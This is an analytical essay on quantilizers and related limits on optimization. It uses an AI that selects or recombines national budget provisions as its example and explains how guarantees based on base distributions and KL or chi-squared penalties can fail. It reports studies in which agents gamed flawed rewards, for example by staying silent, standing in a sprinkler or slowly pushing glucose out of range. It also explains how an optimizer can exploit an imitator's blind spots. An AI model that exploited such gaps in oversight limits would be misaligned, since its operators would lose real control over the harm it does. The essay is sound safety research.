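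In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the problem's constraints. A cap that allowed a violation rate somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is encouraging for design work, where a failed attempt does little harm. A government that wanted to set a cap this way for budgets would need records of many enacted budgets and the harm each one did, and few countries have enough comparable budgets.

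### Ten proposals and a thousand

When a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 chooses among the ten whole budgets, it picks one of the best five at random, and its expected hidden cost is at most twice the average for the pool. With *q* at 0.2, it picks one of the best two at random, and the limit is five times the average.

With *q* at 0.1, only one budget fits above the cutoff, so the quantilizer always takes the one with the highest score. It is now a maximizer, but the hidden cost of its choice is still at most ten times the average. Lowering *q* further changes nothing. In general, when an AI chooses among *k* whole proposals, the hidden cost of its choice can never exceed *k* times the average, no matter how strongly it selects for high scores. This also follows from hidden costs never being negative, since no single budget can have a higher hidden cost than all ten together, and that total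 is ten times the average.

This cap gives much less protection than it seems to. Suppose one budget would bankrupt the state in 20 years, a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other nine have no hidden cost. The average is 100, so the cap, at ten times the average, is 1,000. An AI could choose the ruinous budget with certainty and stay within the cap. It might well do so if its score covers only the first ten years.

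A larger pool improves the guarantee if it still contains only one ruinous budget. Among 1,000 proposals, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100, so its chance of choosing the ruinous one is at most 1%. The table shows this maximum for pools of different sizes.

| Proposals, one of them ruinous | Lottery (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
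| 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |

With ten proposals, even the lottery has a 10% chance of ruin, which is too high for a national budget. With 1,000, the AI can select from the top tenth and keep the risk fairly low.

A theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows a similar effect. Assuming that good options are common, their quantilizer falls short of the best possible result by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 if one option in 1,000 has a faulty reward. If one in ten does, the bound rises to 0.53.

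The guarantee depends on the share of ruinous proposals, though, not on the size of the pool. If one author in ten is careless, 1,000 authors will write about 100 ruinous budgets. These could be the 100 with the highest scores, and the guarantee would again be worthless. Near-copies cause the same problem, because a hundred versions of one disastrous borrowing plan give the quantilizer a hundred chances to pick it.

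In a small pool, then, safety has to come from the care that authors and reviewers take. The cap of *k* still helps work out how much care is enough. If each of the ten budgets has a 1% chance of being secretly ruinous, the chance that the AI picks a ruinous one is at most 10%, even if it always picks the one with the highest score. To lower that limit to 1%, the authors and reviewers would have to reduce the risk for each budget to 0.1%. Ten budgets of 5,000 words each total 50,000 words, about the length of a short novel, so several independent teams could read all of them closely.

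Adding 990 budgets of the same quality would require expert authors and the same careful review for each one. Recombination seems much easier, since the ten existing budgets already yield 10<sup>20</sup> packages. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would again have at most a 1% chance of choosing a ruinous package if no more than one in 1,000 were ruinous. But the authors checked only ten of the packages, and their care is no evidence that ruinous packages are equally rare among the rest.

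## Defining the base distribution over recombined packages

The quantilizer's guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution, so the operators must decide how likely each mixture should be under the base before they can extend the guarantee to mixtures. They have three main options.

| Base distribution | Chance of each original budget | Chance of each mixture | What the guarantee compares the AI with |
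|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proposal | 1 in 10 | 0 | Ten budgets that people wrote and checked |
| Recombined | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | All possible packages, nearly all of them unread |
| Learned | Depends on the model | Depends on the model, rarely 0 | A model's estimate of what people might propose |

### The ten original budgets as the base

A quantilizer with the whole-proposal base never picks a mixture, because it gives no probability to options the base leaves out. To get mixtures, the operators would have to depart from the quantilizer's rule. They might let the AI draw one of the best five budgets and then replace one provision if that raises the score. The result would share 19 of its 20 provisions with a budget somebody wrote and checked, so it might seem almost as safe.

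Carey gives a theorem, credited to Taylor, that covers this case. If an agent gives any probability to an option whose base probability is zero, its expected loss has no upper limit. To prove this, suppose that the amended package has a hidden cost of *m* and every other package has none. The average hidden cost under the base is then zero, however large *m* is, because the base never draws the amended package. If the AI picks that package one time in 1,000, its expected hidden cost is *m*/1,000, which is 1 if *m* is 1,000 and 1,000 if *m* is a million. The guarantee would limit this cost to a multiple of the base average, but every multiple of zero is zero, so the guarantee cannot hold.

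A human budget with one changed provision has zero probability under the base distribution, just like a budget assembled from all ten authors, because the distribution records only how likely each package is, not how similar two packages are. Even one change can matter. If Author 3's spending rule is replaced by one that promises Author 7's pension without Author 7's taxes, careful work on the other 19 provisions won't prevent the debt.

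The theorem shows only that safe original budgets don't guarantee safe mixtures. Operators can still limit the expected cost if they know the worst that any budget could do. If the worst possible hidden cost is 1,000 and the AI picks a mixture one time in 1,000, mixtures add at most 1 to the expected cost. But an AI that picks mixtures so rarely provides hardly any of their benefit, and if it always picks them, the only limit on the expected cost is the worst case of 1,000.

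### Giving every package the same chance

The recombined base gives every package a probability of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, so none has probability zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then draws from the best 10<sup>19</sup> packages, and its expected hidden cost is again at most ten times the average under the base. The proof is the same as for whole proposals.

However, the average itself has changed. The ten original budgets together hold only 10<sup>-19</sup> of the probability, so the care that went into them has practically no effect on the average. Even if each had a hidden cost of 1,000, they would add only 10<sup>-16</sup> to it.

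The recombined base also doesn't make strange mixtures less likely. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, a quantilizer avoids a perverse way of curing cancer, such as causing more of some other fatal illness, because that strategy is bizarre under the base distribution. Under the recombined base, a package that takes two provisions from each of ten rivals is exactly as likely as the budget Author 3 wrote. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how the operators specify the base. Equal probabilities simplify the calculations, but they don't describe how people write budgets.

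The operators could still estimate the average harm by drawing packages at random and asking experts to read them. If the experts read 299 random packages and found no ruinous ones, the operators could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all packages were ruinous. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would then have at most a 10% chance of choosing one. To lower that limit to 1%, the experts would have to read 2,995 packages, about 15 million words in all, and again find nothing. That is possible, and the amount of reading doesn't depend on how many packages exist. But the experts must be able to recognize a ruinous budget when they read it. A clash between two provisions is easier to miss in a random mixture, because nobody designed the package and can explain how its parts should work together.

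### When mixing leaves the average harm unchanged

The operators don't need to read any mixtures if the hidden cost is additive, meaning that each provision adds the same harm to any package that contains it. The whole-proposal base and the recombined base then have the same average hidden cost. This follows from the linearity of expectation, a basic rule of probability, though nobody appears to have published the result for policy packages.

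Write *c*(*i*, *j*) for the hidden cost of Author *i*'s provision on matter *j*. Under the whole-proposal base, each author's budget has a probability of 1/*k*, and its cost is the sum over its provisions, so the average is

(1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*)

Under the recombined base, each provision on matter *j* has a probability of 1/*k*, and the expected cost of the package is the sum of the expected costs on each matter:

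Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*(*i*, *j*)

Both averages add the same 200 costs in a different order and divide by ten. The two bases differ only in which provisions appear together, which doesn't affect the average of an additive cost. If the 200 costs add up to 100, the average is 10 under both bases, and a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 has an expected hidden cost of at most 20 under both. The guarantee is therefore unchanged, and the care that authors took with each provision still counts.

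A maximizer choosing from all 10<sup>20</sup> packages also incurs at most ten times the average package's hidden cost, because no package's hidden cost can exceed the total for all 200 provisions, which is ten times that average.

But an equal limit doesn't mean the actual harm will be equal. Suppose each author postpones one bill of 10 until after the ten years that the AI's score covers, each on a different matter. Every original budget then has a hidden cost of exactly 10, so an AI that chooses a whole proposal always does 10 units of harm. In a mixture, the hidden cost can be anywhere from 0 to 100. Because postponing a bill saves money within the ten years, an AI that maximizes the score will probably include all ten postponements and reach 100.

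The equality fails when harm depends on which provisions appear together. Suppose the harm requires *m* particular provisions, each on a different matter. A random mixture contains all of them with probability 10<sup>-*m*</sup>, whoever wrote them. A random whole proposal contains them with probability 1/10 if they all come from one author, and never if they come from several. Mixing therefore lowers the probability of a harmful pair from 10% to 1% when one author wrote both provisions. If the harmful pair is Author 3's flat tax and Author 7's pension, mixing raises the probability from zero to 1%, and no multiple of the old average harm, which was zero, can bound the new average.

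### One tainted author

Which base distribution is more dangerous can depend on how harm grows with the number of tainted provisions. Suppose Author 10 wants to damage the state and has tainted all 20 provisions of their budget, while the other nine budgets are harmless. A random whole proposal has a one-in-ten chance of containing 20 tainted provisions and otherwise contains none, so it averages 2. A random mixture has a one-in-ten chance of a tainted provision on each of the 20 matters, so it also averages 2. If each tainted provision did a fixed amount of harm, the two base distributions would be equally dangerous.

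Now suppose the state survives a few tainted provisions but collapses once a package contains a certain number of them. The table shows the share of packages that would cause this collapse.

| Tainted provisions needed for ruin | Whole-proposal base | Recombined base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 10% | 61% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% |
| 4 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.0007% |
| 20 | 10% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |

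If a single tainted provision is enough for ruin, a mixture is safe only if it avoids Author 10 on all 20 matters. About 12% of mixtures do (0.9<sup>20</sup>), and the other 88% are ruinous. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 could then pick a ruinous package every time, whereas with whole budgets it could pick one at most 20% of the time. If ruin takes five tainted provisions, mixing is safer, because the most often the quantilizer could pick a ruinous package is 8.6% of the time with mixtures and still 20% with whole budgets. If ruin takes all 20, mixing practically eliminates the danger under the recombined base.

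Sabotage could work through a single provision or through several that do harm only together. A clause that makes the treasury guarantee every private bank's debts might bankrupt the state by itself. A plan to steal public money might need three provisions: one that removes the auditor, one that permits secret accounts and one that lets ministers award contracts without competition. If the plan needs exactly those three, only one random mixture in 1,000 contains them all. Mixing therefore breaks up this kind of plan, but if a budget has several clauses that are each ruinous alone, mixing spreads them over more packages. A saboteur who knew that the AI would mix proposals would try to make each provision harmful by itself. An honest author could do the same damage by making a bad mistake in every provision, though this is much less likely.

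The operators usually won't know which row of the table applies. They can estimate how many provisions are bad by reading the ten budgets, but the average number of bad provisions is the same in every row. To know whether mixing is safe, they also need to know how the bad provisions do harm.

### A learned model of what people might propose

A real author is much less likely to propose a package with a 20% flat tax and generous public pensions than one that combines two moderate budgets. The recombined base gives both packages the same probability, and the whole-proposal base gives both zero. A base distribution from a model trained on past budgets, bills and amendments could assign them different probabilities, and it would be closer to the kind Taylor had in mind.

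*renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses training an agent not to give any action much more probability than a separate distribution does. It mentions a learned estimate of human actions as one candidate for that distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a simple way to get such an estimate. The operators train a language model on human writing and ask it to continue a text in which a good person explains how to carry out a task. Each continuation is a draw from the base distribution, and the quantilizer selects among many of them.

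The post also describes how this can go wrong. The model might imitate someone who only believes that they are good. As *q* gets smaller, the selected texts come from less typical writers, perhaps even from an imitation of a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant and kind biologist. The method is also inefficient. Keeping the best 1% takes about 100 draws for each text the operators use and gives only 6.6 bits of selection.

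One commenter on the post thought the trade-off between safety and selection mattered less than the chance that the human writing was unsafe to begin with. Another argued that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. The guarantee requires only that the average cost under the base distribution be finite. But if one draw in a billion is catastrophic, the operators could inspect thousands of draws and still have little idea what that average is.

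For budgets, the operators must also decide whose proposals the model should predict. A very accurate model of one finance minister might predict a single budget with near certainty, which would leave the AI nothing to choose from. A model of everyone who might write a budget would provide plenty of choice, but it would include careless and malicious authors. The operators could train the model only on budgets that turned out well, but few countries have many of those, and past budgets may have worked because of conditions that no longer exist.

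### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Even if the operators settle these questions and train the model only on safe budgets, the guarantee limits the AI's harm relative to the model, not relative to the people the model imitates. If those people would propose a particular ruinous package one time in a billion, a quantilizer based on their true behaviour, with *q* at 0.01, would pick it at most one time in ten million. If the model was trained on too few budgets to rule the package out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same quantilizer could pick it one time in ten.

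Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed why such errors are hard to avoid. Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty if it moves too far from the imitator. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, in units called nats. To calculate it, they divide each action's probability under the new behaviour by its probability under the imitator, take the natural logarithm, and average over the actions that the new behaviour produces. The quantilizer's cap of 1/*q* on this ratio keeps it within ln(1/*q*) nats of its base, or about 4.6 nats if *q* is 0.01.

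The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training usually makes people's divergence from the model small, which forces the model to give enough probability to everything that people do. Giving a little probability to things people never do barely increases this divergence. For example, if people would never propose a certain package and the model gives it a probability of 1%, this adds only about 0.01 nats. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could choose that package every time, and its divergence would be about 4.6 nats from the model but infinite from people.

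Cohen and colleagues proved that more data hardly helps an idealized imitator with this problem. Their imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the humans behave, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Adding an instruction to a program that predicts the humans well can make it start maximizing the reward once some event happens for the first time. Until then, the original and modified programs make the same predictions, so earlier data cannot favour either one. If the added instruction were only 10 bits long, the modified program would keep at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight.

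The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the humans becoming maximizers after the event. An agent that wants a high reward can wait for the event and then behave as the longer program predicts. The agent's divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and a performance target, plus a small constant. This limit doesn't directly depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises the limit, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

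The theorem concerns an agent that acts over a long period, so it doesn't apply directly to a single choice of budget. But a language model writes a budget one piece at a time, and something similar could happen as it writes. Suppose a draft begins with a 20% flat tax and a large public pension, and no budget in the training data contains both. The model has little evidence about which borrowing rule a person would write next. It has to spread its probability over many rules, including some that no sensible author would combine with the first two policies, and the AI can choose the highest-scoring one. Under free choice, the packages are full of combinations that nobody has written, so this would be normal.

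An experiment in the same paper found a mild version of the problem. An AI agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the language model Mixtral. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, but it had to stay close to Mixtral, within a limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, so the agent got half the maximum reward for every empty reply. With the 10-nat limit, it did the same less consistently.

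A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer that keeps about one option in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent was probably much further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

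The agents used much of their allowance at the start to establish the silence, and could then continue it while using little more. Longer conversations with the same total limit were no better, and at 20 nats the share of empty replies increased. The researchers advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per word.

This evidence is limited because the experiment used few agents and language models that are now several generations old, and a silent teacher is far from catastrophic. The experiment also tested only part of the theory, since silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. But it showed that an optimizer can find behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, and a budget-writing AI would have far more unfamiliar combinations to search.

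A quantilizer at least avoids one weakness of a KL limit, which constrains only an average over the options. With the recombined base, an agent could give a single package a 1% chance, 10<sup>18</sup> times its base probability, and remain within about 0.4 nats of the base. A quantilizer with the same maximum divergence has *q* at 0.67 and can't make any package more than 1.5 times as likely as it is under the base. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not extremely rare, an agent can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the base.

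In their tests, the reward models mostly seemed to have light tails, so this failure may be uncommon in practice. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure could make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues considered a limit on total variation distance, which restricts how much probability an agent may move from some actions to others. Even when the base is a perfectly trusted person, an agent under this limit adds probability only to the actions with the highest expected reward. An AI that could move 1% of the probability would put all of that 1% on the best-scoring packages. The quantilizer's cap on each package's probability is better than a limit on either measure, but it can't correct a base that already gives a ruinous package too much probability.

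### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model that remains plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. If three models fit the past budgets well and give some mixture a probability of 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

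If one of the plausible models describes the humans correctly, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. An agent that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the humans. The same method can repair the quantilizer's guarantee. If the AI makes no package more than 1/*q* times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it also makes none more than 1/*q* times as likely as real authors do.

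The researchers had no practical way to compute this imitator, and suggested only that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. Even a perfect version would severely restrict mixing, because it excludes any mixture that even one plausible model gives zero probability, and this will often happen with unfamiliar mixtures. The AI would then mostly propose familiar packages or ask for help. An earlier result on the same imitator shows that the chance of asking falls to zero over time, but this might take many years for a government that writes one budget a year.

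A search found no published rebuttal of the paper by Cohen and colleagues. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) later took a different approach to the same problem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that rewards could be as low as −*L*, a large negative number. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. If its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if *L* is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event that has a short description.

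"A budget combines provisions by two authors" is a very short description, so this agent would leave the first such budget to a mentor. Once a mentor had enacted one, combining two authors' provisions would no longer be new, and protection would depend on more specific events. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit of description. Picking out one of the 17,100 new pairs of provisions takes about 14 bits, so protecting against every new pair would require an *L* about 17,100 times as large. The agent would then avoid the good new pairs along with the bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell helpful novelty from harmful novelty and can't be computed exactly.

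Another possibility is to make the score pessimistic instead of the base. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that language models trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward did better without a KL limit than with one, even though they moved far from the base. A pessimistic score might similarly mark down any package whose value is too uncertain. But this requires identifying those packages, and a score that leaves out the independence of the courts may come with a low uncertainty estimate even for a budget that destroys that independence.

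The operators could also ask each proposer for a range of acceptable packages, with a probability for each, instead of a single budget. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) provides a method for combining such distributions when some of the sources may be malicious. The algorithm picks a source at random, draws an option from it, and is more likely to accept the option if many of the other sources were also likely to produce it. It returns nothing if it has accepted no option after *R* attempts. The chance of an unsafe result is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest sources, even if all the others are malicious and nobody knows which they are.

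Applied to the ten budgets as written, the method would always return nothing, because each author gives all the probability to a different package. If the authors gave ranges instead, and the operators trusted at least nine of the ten, a package could get through only if two or more authors had given it some probability. Author 10 could then not get a ruinous package through alone, but under the recombined base could spoil 88% of packages by writing 20 provisions that are each ruinous by themselves. The drawback is that the AI could return only mixtures that more than one author had already thought acceptable. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models often overlap very little in the outputs they give probability to, and ten rival politicians might not overlap at all.

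## Choosing provision by provision instead of package by package

The recombined base draws the provision on each matter independently, and the AI could select provisions the same way. It could rank the ten tax rules and draw one from the best five, then do the same for spending, borrowing and the other 17 matters. This gives a far weaker guarantee than drawing from the best half of all packages, because the factor of two that applied once to the whole package now applies 20 times, once for each matter.

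### From a factor of two to a factor of a million

With *q* at 0.5, a quantilizer that ranks whole packages draws from the best half, which is 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> packages. A package with a poor tax rule can be in that half if its provisions on other matters are good enough to make up for it. A quantilizer that ranks the provisions on each matter separately never uses the worst five on any matter, so it draws from only 5<sup>20</sup> packages, or one in 1,048,576 of all possible packages.

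On each matter, this AI makes no provision more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. The probability of a package is the product of the probabilities of its *n* provisions, so the factors multiply:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup> *p*(*a*)

The rest of the proof is the same as before, and the expected hidden cost is at most (1/*q*)<sup>*n*</sup> times the base average. For 20 provisions and a *q* of 0.5, the bound is 1,048,576 times the base average, compared with twice the base average when choosing whole packages.

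Harm can reach this limit. Suppose that on every matter, five authors pay for their provision by borrowing, and these five provisions get the highest scores because the debts come due after the ten years that the score covers. The state can carry the debt from 19 matters but goes bankrupt if it borrows on all 20. A random package causes bankruptcy with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If the AI draws from the best half of packages, the risk is at most 1 in 524,288. If it draws from the best half of the provisions on each matter, the resulting package always includes borrowing on all 20, so bankruptcy is certain. Bankruptcy would also be certain if borrowing on 18 matters were enough to cause it, although only about one random package in 5,000 would then be ruinous.

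Choosing provision by provision produces higher scores. Suppose the ten provisions on each matter score from 1 to 10, and a package's score is the sum of its provisions' scores.

| Procedure | Average score | Maximum multiple of the base's hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any package at random | 110 | 1 |
| Best half of packages | 120 | 2 |
| Best 96.6% on each matter | 113 | 2 |
| Best half on each matter | 160 | 1,048,576 |
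| Best provision on each matter | 200 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

To keep the factor at 2 while ranking provisions, the AI has to set *q* at 0.966 on each matter. That removes only about a third of the worst provision's probability and nothing from the other nine, so there is hardly any selection.

Ranking provisions doesn't save much work either. An AI can choose a whole package without listing all 10<sup>20</sup> of them. It scores a few thousand random packages to estimate the median, then draws new packages until one scores above the median, which takes two draws on average.

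### Taylor's two games

Taylor used a smaller example to show the difference. In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely.

Each pair of numbers can be drawn as a point in a square, with the first number measured along the bottom and the second up the side. Equal areas are equally likely. The pairs that add up to at least 1.5 form a triangle in the top right corner that covers an eighth of the square, so they are the best 12.5% of pairs. The triangle includes pairs such as 0.55 and 0.98, in which an excellent second number makes up for a mediocre first one.

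If the player instead keeps the best 12.5% in each game, both numbers must be at least 0.875. These pairs form a small square in the same corner, inside the triangle, covering 1/64 of the large square. Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in this small square. A pair drawn from the base distribution falls there one time in 64, a pair drawn from the triangle falls there one time in eight, and a pair whose numbers are selected separately always does. Selecting pairs therefore multiplies the expected harm by 8, and selecting separately multiplies it by 64.

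With only two games, the player could bring the factor back to 8 by keeping the best 35% in each. The average winnings would be 1.65, only slightly less than the 1.67 from selecting pairs. With 20 provisions, the same fix gives up most of the gain. As the table shows, an AI that selects each provision separately under a factor of 2 gains about 3 points over the lottery instead of 10.

### When only a few provisions cause the harm

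If the hidden cost is additive, selecting by provision is as safe as selecting by package. Taylor proved this for repeated games, and the proof carries over to budgets. The AI multiplies the expected cost on each matter by at most 1/*q*, so it multiplies the expected total by at most 1/*q* too. When *q* is 0.5, the expected total is at most twice the pool's average, because additive costs have the same average in whole proposals and in random mixtures. Operators who were sure that the hidden cost is additive could therefore select by provision and get an average score of 160 instead of 120 under the same guarantee.

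The argument also extends to harm that depends on a few provisions at a time, a case between Taylor's two. Suppose the hidden cost is a sum of nonnegative terms, each depending on at most *m* provisions. The AI raises the probability of any particular combination of *m* provisions by a factor of at most (1/*q*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the expected total cost rises by at most the same factor, however long the budget is. With *q* at 0.5, the factor is 4 for pairs, 8 for groups of three and 32 for groups of five.

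For example, a random mixture combines Author 3's flat tax with Author 7's pension 1% of the time. Selecting by package could raise this to 2%, and selecting by provision could raise it to 4%, which is worse but not disastrous. Selecting by provision could make harm a million times more likely only if the harm depended on all 20 matters together, as it does with the debts in the borrowing example. So how policies interact in practice matters more here than how many provisions a budget has.

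### A program hidden in stock trades

Taylor gave a deliberately far-fetched example as a reason to distrust the additive assumption. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution chooses between the two by coin flip. Another computer adds a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program.

Suppose the AI's trades encode the source code of a dangerous AI. Coin flips would produce that exact sequence with probability 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Each trade had a base probability of 50%, so the AI made none of them more than twice as likely. If harm were additive across trades, the AI would therefore be at most twice as harmful as flipping a coin for each trade, but this harm depends on the whole sequence.

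Taylor argued that a limit on each choice does not by itself rule out a disastrous sequence. She did not claim that separate quantilization would write this program, and she suspected that selecting separately is usually safe. An AI that picks trades for profit has no reason to pick ones that match the code. She asked for an assumption weaker than additivity that would still exclude the program. One candidate is to assume that harm comes only from small groups of choices. This allows for clashes between two or three provisions but excludes harm that depends on a million trades.

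Budgets are in one way more worrying than the stock-trading example, where the profitable trades and the dangerous code have nothing in common. In a budget, a single flaw in the score can favour the same kind of provision on every matter. If the score leaves out distant debts, for instance, it will favour borrowing on all 20 matters.

### Tracking where a sequence of decisions leads

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to sequences of decisions. She used a finite *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities for the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative.

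Her method compares the agent with a trusted reference policy, but does not limit each action separately. It looks at how much time the agent spends in each state, with more weight on earlier times if the operators care less about the distant future. If *Z*(*s*) is the share of time in state *s*, the agent maximizes

average reward − *η* × max<sub>*s*</sub> [*Z*<sub>agent</sub>(*s*)/*Z*<sub>reference</sub>(*s*)]

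*η* sets how much weight to give the hidden penalty. The formula uses the largest ratio because the worst case puts the entire penalty on the state whose share of time has grown the most. If later times are discounted by a constant factor at each step, the agent can base its decision on the current state alone, though it may have to choose at random. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

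The guarantee requires the total hidden penalty to be a weighted average of the penalties in the states the agent visits. A state must therefore record everything that could combine to cause harm. If it records only the public debt, divided into 100 levels, the method can protect against a pension that slowly bankrupts the treasury, but not against a law that removes the auditor followed by another that permits secret accounts, because the debt may be the same with or without those laws. If the state records every provision adopted so far, the method can protect against any harmful combination of provisions, but there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> states, and even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is too slow. The method also assumes that the AI knows how each action changes the probabilities, and no government knows this about its budget.

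### Small changes that add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a similar idea in simulations. The researchers trained agents on flawed scores and penalized them for departing from a base policy. One penalty compared the agent's choice in each situation with the base policy's choice. The other compared how often each combination of situation and action occurred during a run under the agent's policy and under the base policy.

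In a simulation of blood glucose control, the score prioritized the cost of insulin and neglected the patient's health. An agent with the first kind of penalty learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looked normal, but together the doses moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The second kind of penalty detects this, because the base policy rarely lets a patient reach such levels.

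The other simulations had different flaws:

- In traffic control, the score was the average speed of all cars, and the true aim was short journeys. An agent without a penalty stopped its car on the on-ramp for good, so that traffic on the highway never had to slow down.
- In pandemic control, the score left out the political cost of some decisions about lockdowns.
- In a small grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could earn points by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered.

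The table gives the median result over five runs, measured by the true aim. Higher numbers are better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence as their measure of distance.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on each action | Penalty on the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 |
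| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The penalty on the whole course did better in all four, although the advantage in traffic was small. For glucose and the pandemic, penalizing each action prevented a disaster but brought no improvement over the base policy. The results somewhat overstate how well both methods would do in practice, because the table shows the best of several penalty strengths as judged by the true aim, which operators can't see. The choice of strength matters a great deal. At the greatest strength tested for glucose, the penalty on the whole course gave −113,300, well below the base policy.

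Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that for a very broad class of penalties on separate actions, there is some environment in which an agent improves its penalized score and still does worse than the base policy. In their construction, an agent that leaves a good state for a bad one cannot return. The base policy leaves with a small probability at each step, and the agent doubles that probability, say from 1% to 2%. Its behaviour barely changes at any one step, but the time it spends in the good state falls by about a third.

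For the whole course, they proved a positive result. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the true value under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of *Q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1 over the agent's choices. Measured in standard deviations of the base distribution,

gain in true value ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

This applies to a single choice of package as well, and it doesn't require hidden effects to be harmful. Suppose *r* is 0.9 and provisions score from 1 to 10 as before. Drawing from the best half of packages raises the score by 0.8 standard deviations, with χ² equal to 1, so the true value rises by at least 0.4. Drawing from the best half on each matter raises the score by 3.9 standard deviations, but χ² is over a million. The formula then allows a loss of about 490 standard deviations, which is too large for the guarantee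 to be useful.

The operators would still have to estimate *r* by judging the true value of random mixtures, which is hard if the judges overlook the harms that the score omits.

### A government that settles one matter a year

Governments rarely replace a whole budget law. Suppose a government settles one matter a year for 20 years, and each time the AI draws from the best five of the ten provisions. An annual review would find that no provision was more than twice as likely to be chosen as in a lottery. After 20 years, the complete law could still be about a million times as likely as in a lottery.

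The factor depends on how many separate selections the AI makes. The AI could make fewer by planning several years at a time, drawing each plan from the best half of the possible plans for those years.

| Length of each plan | Number of selections | Maximum factor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 2 |
| 10 years | 2 | 4 |
| 5 years | 4 | 16 |
| 2 years | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1 year | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A single 20-year plan has the best guarantee, but the government would have to follow it even after a war or a recession. If it draws the remaining provisions again halfway through, the factor rises to 4. For tasks with many steps, Carey likewise treats the agent's entire policy as one action and counts rewards over a whole episode.

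A government that wants to decide every year could set a limit for the whole period and track how much of it has been used. If the factors for all the years multiply to no more than 16, the final law has the same guarantee as one made from four five-year plans. The AI could select strictly on four matters and draw the other 16 at random, or select very mildly on all 20. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for language models. The KL divergences for each word add up to the divergence for the whole text, because only one sequence of words leads to each unfinished draft. Provisions settled in a fixed order have the same property. Keeping the best half on each matter uses 0.69 nats a year, which adds up to 13.9 nats over 20 years.

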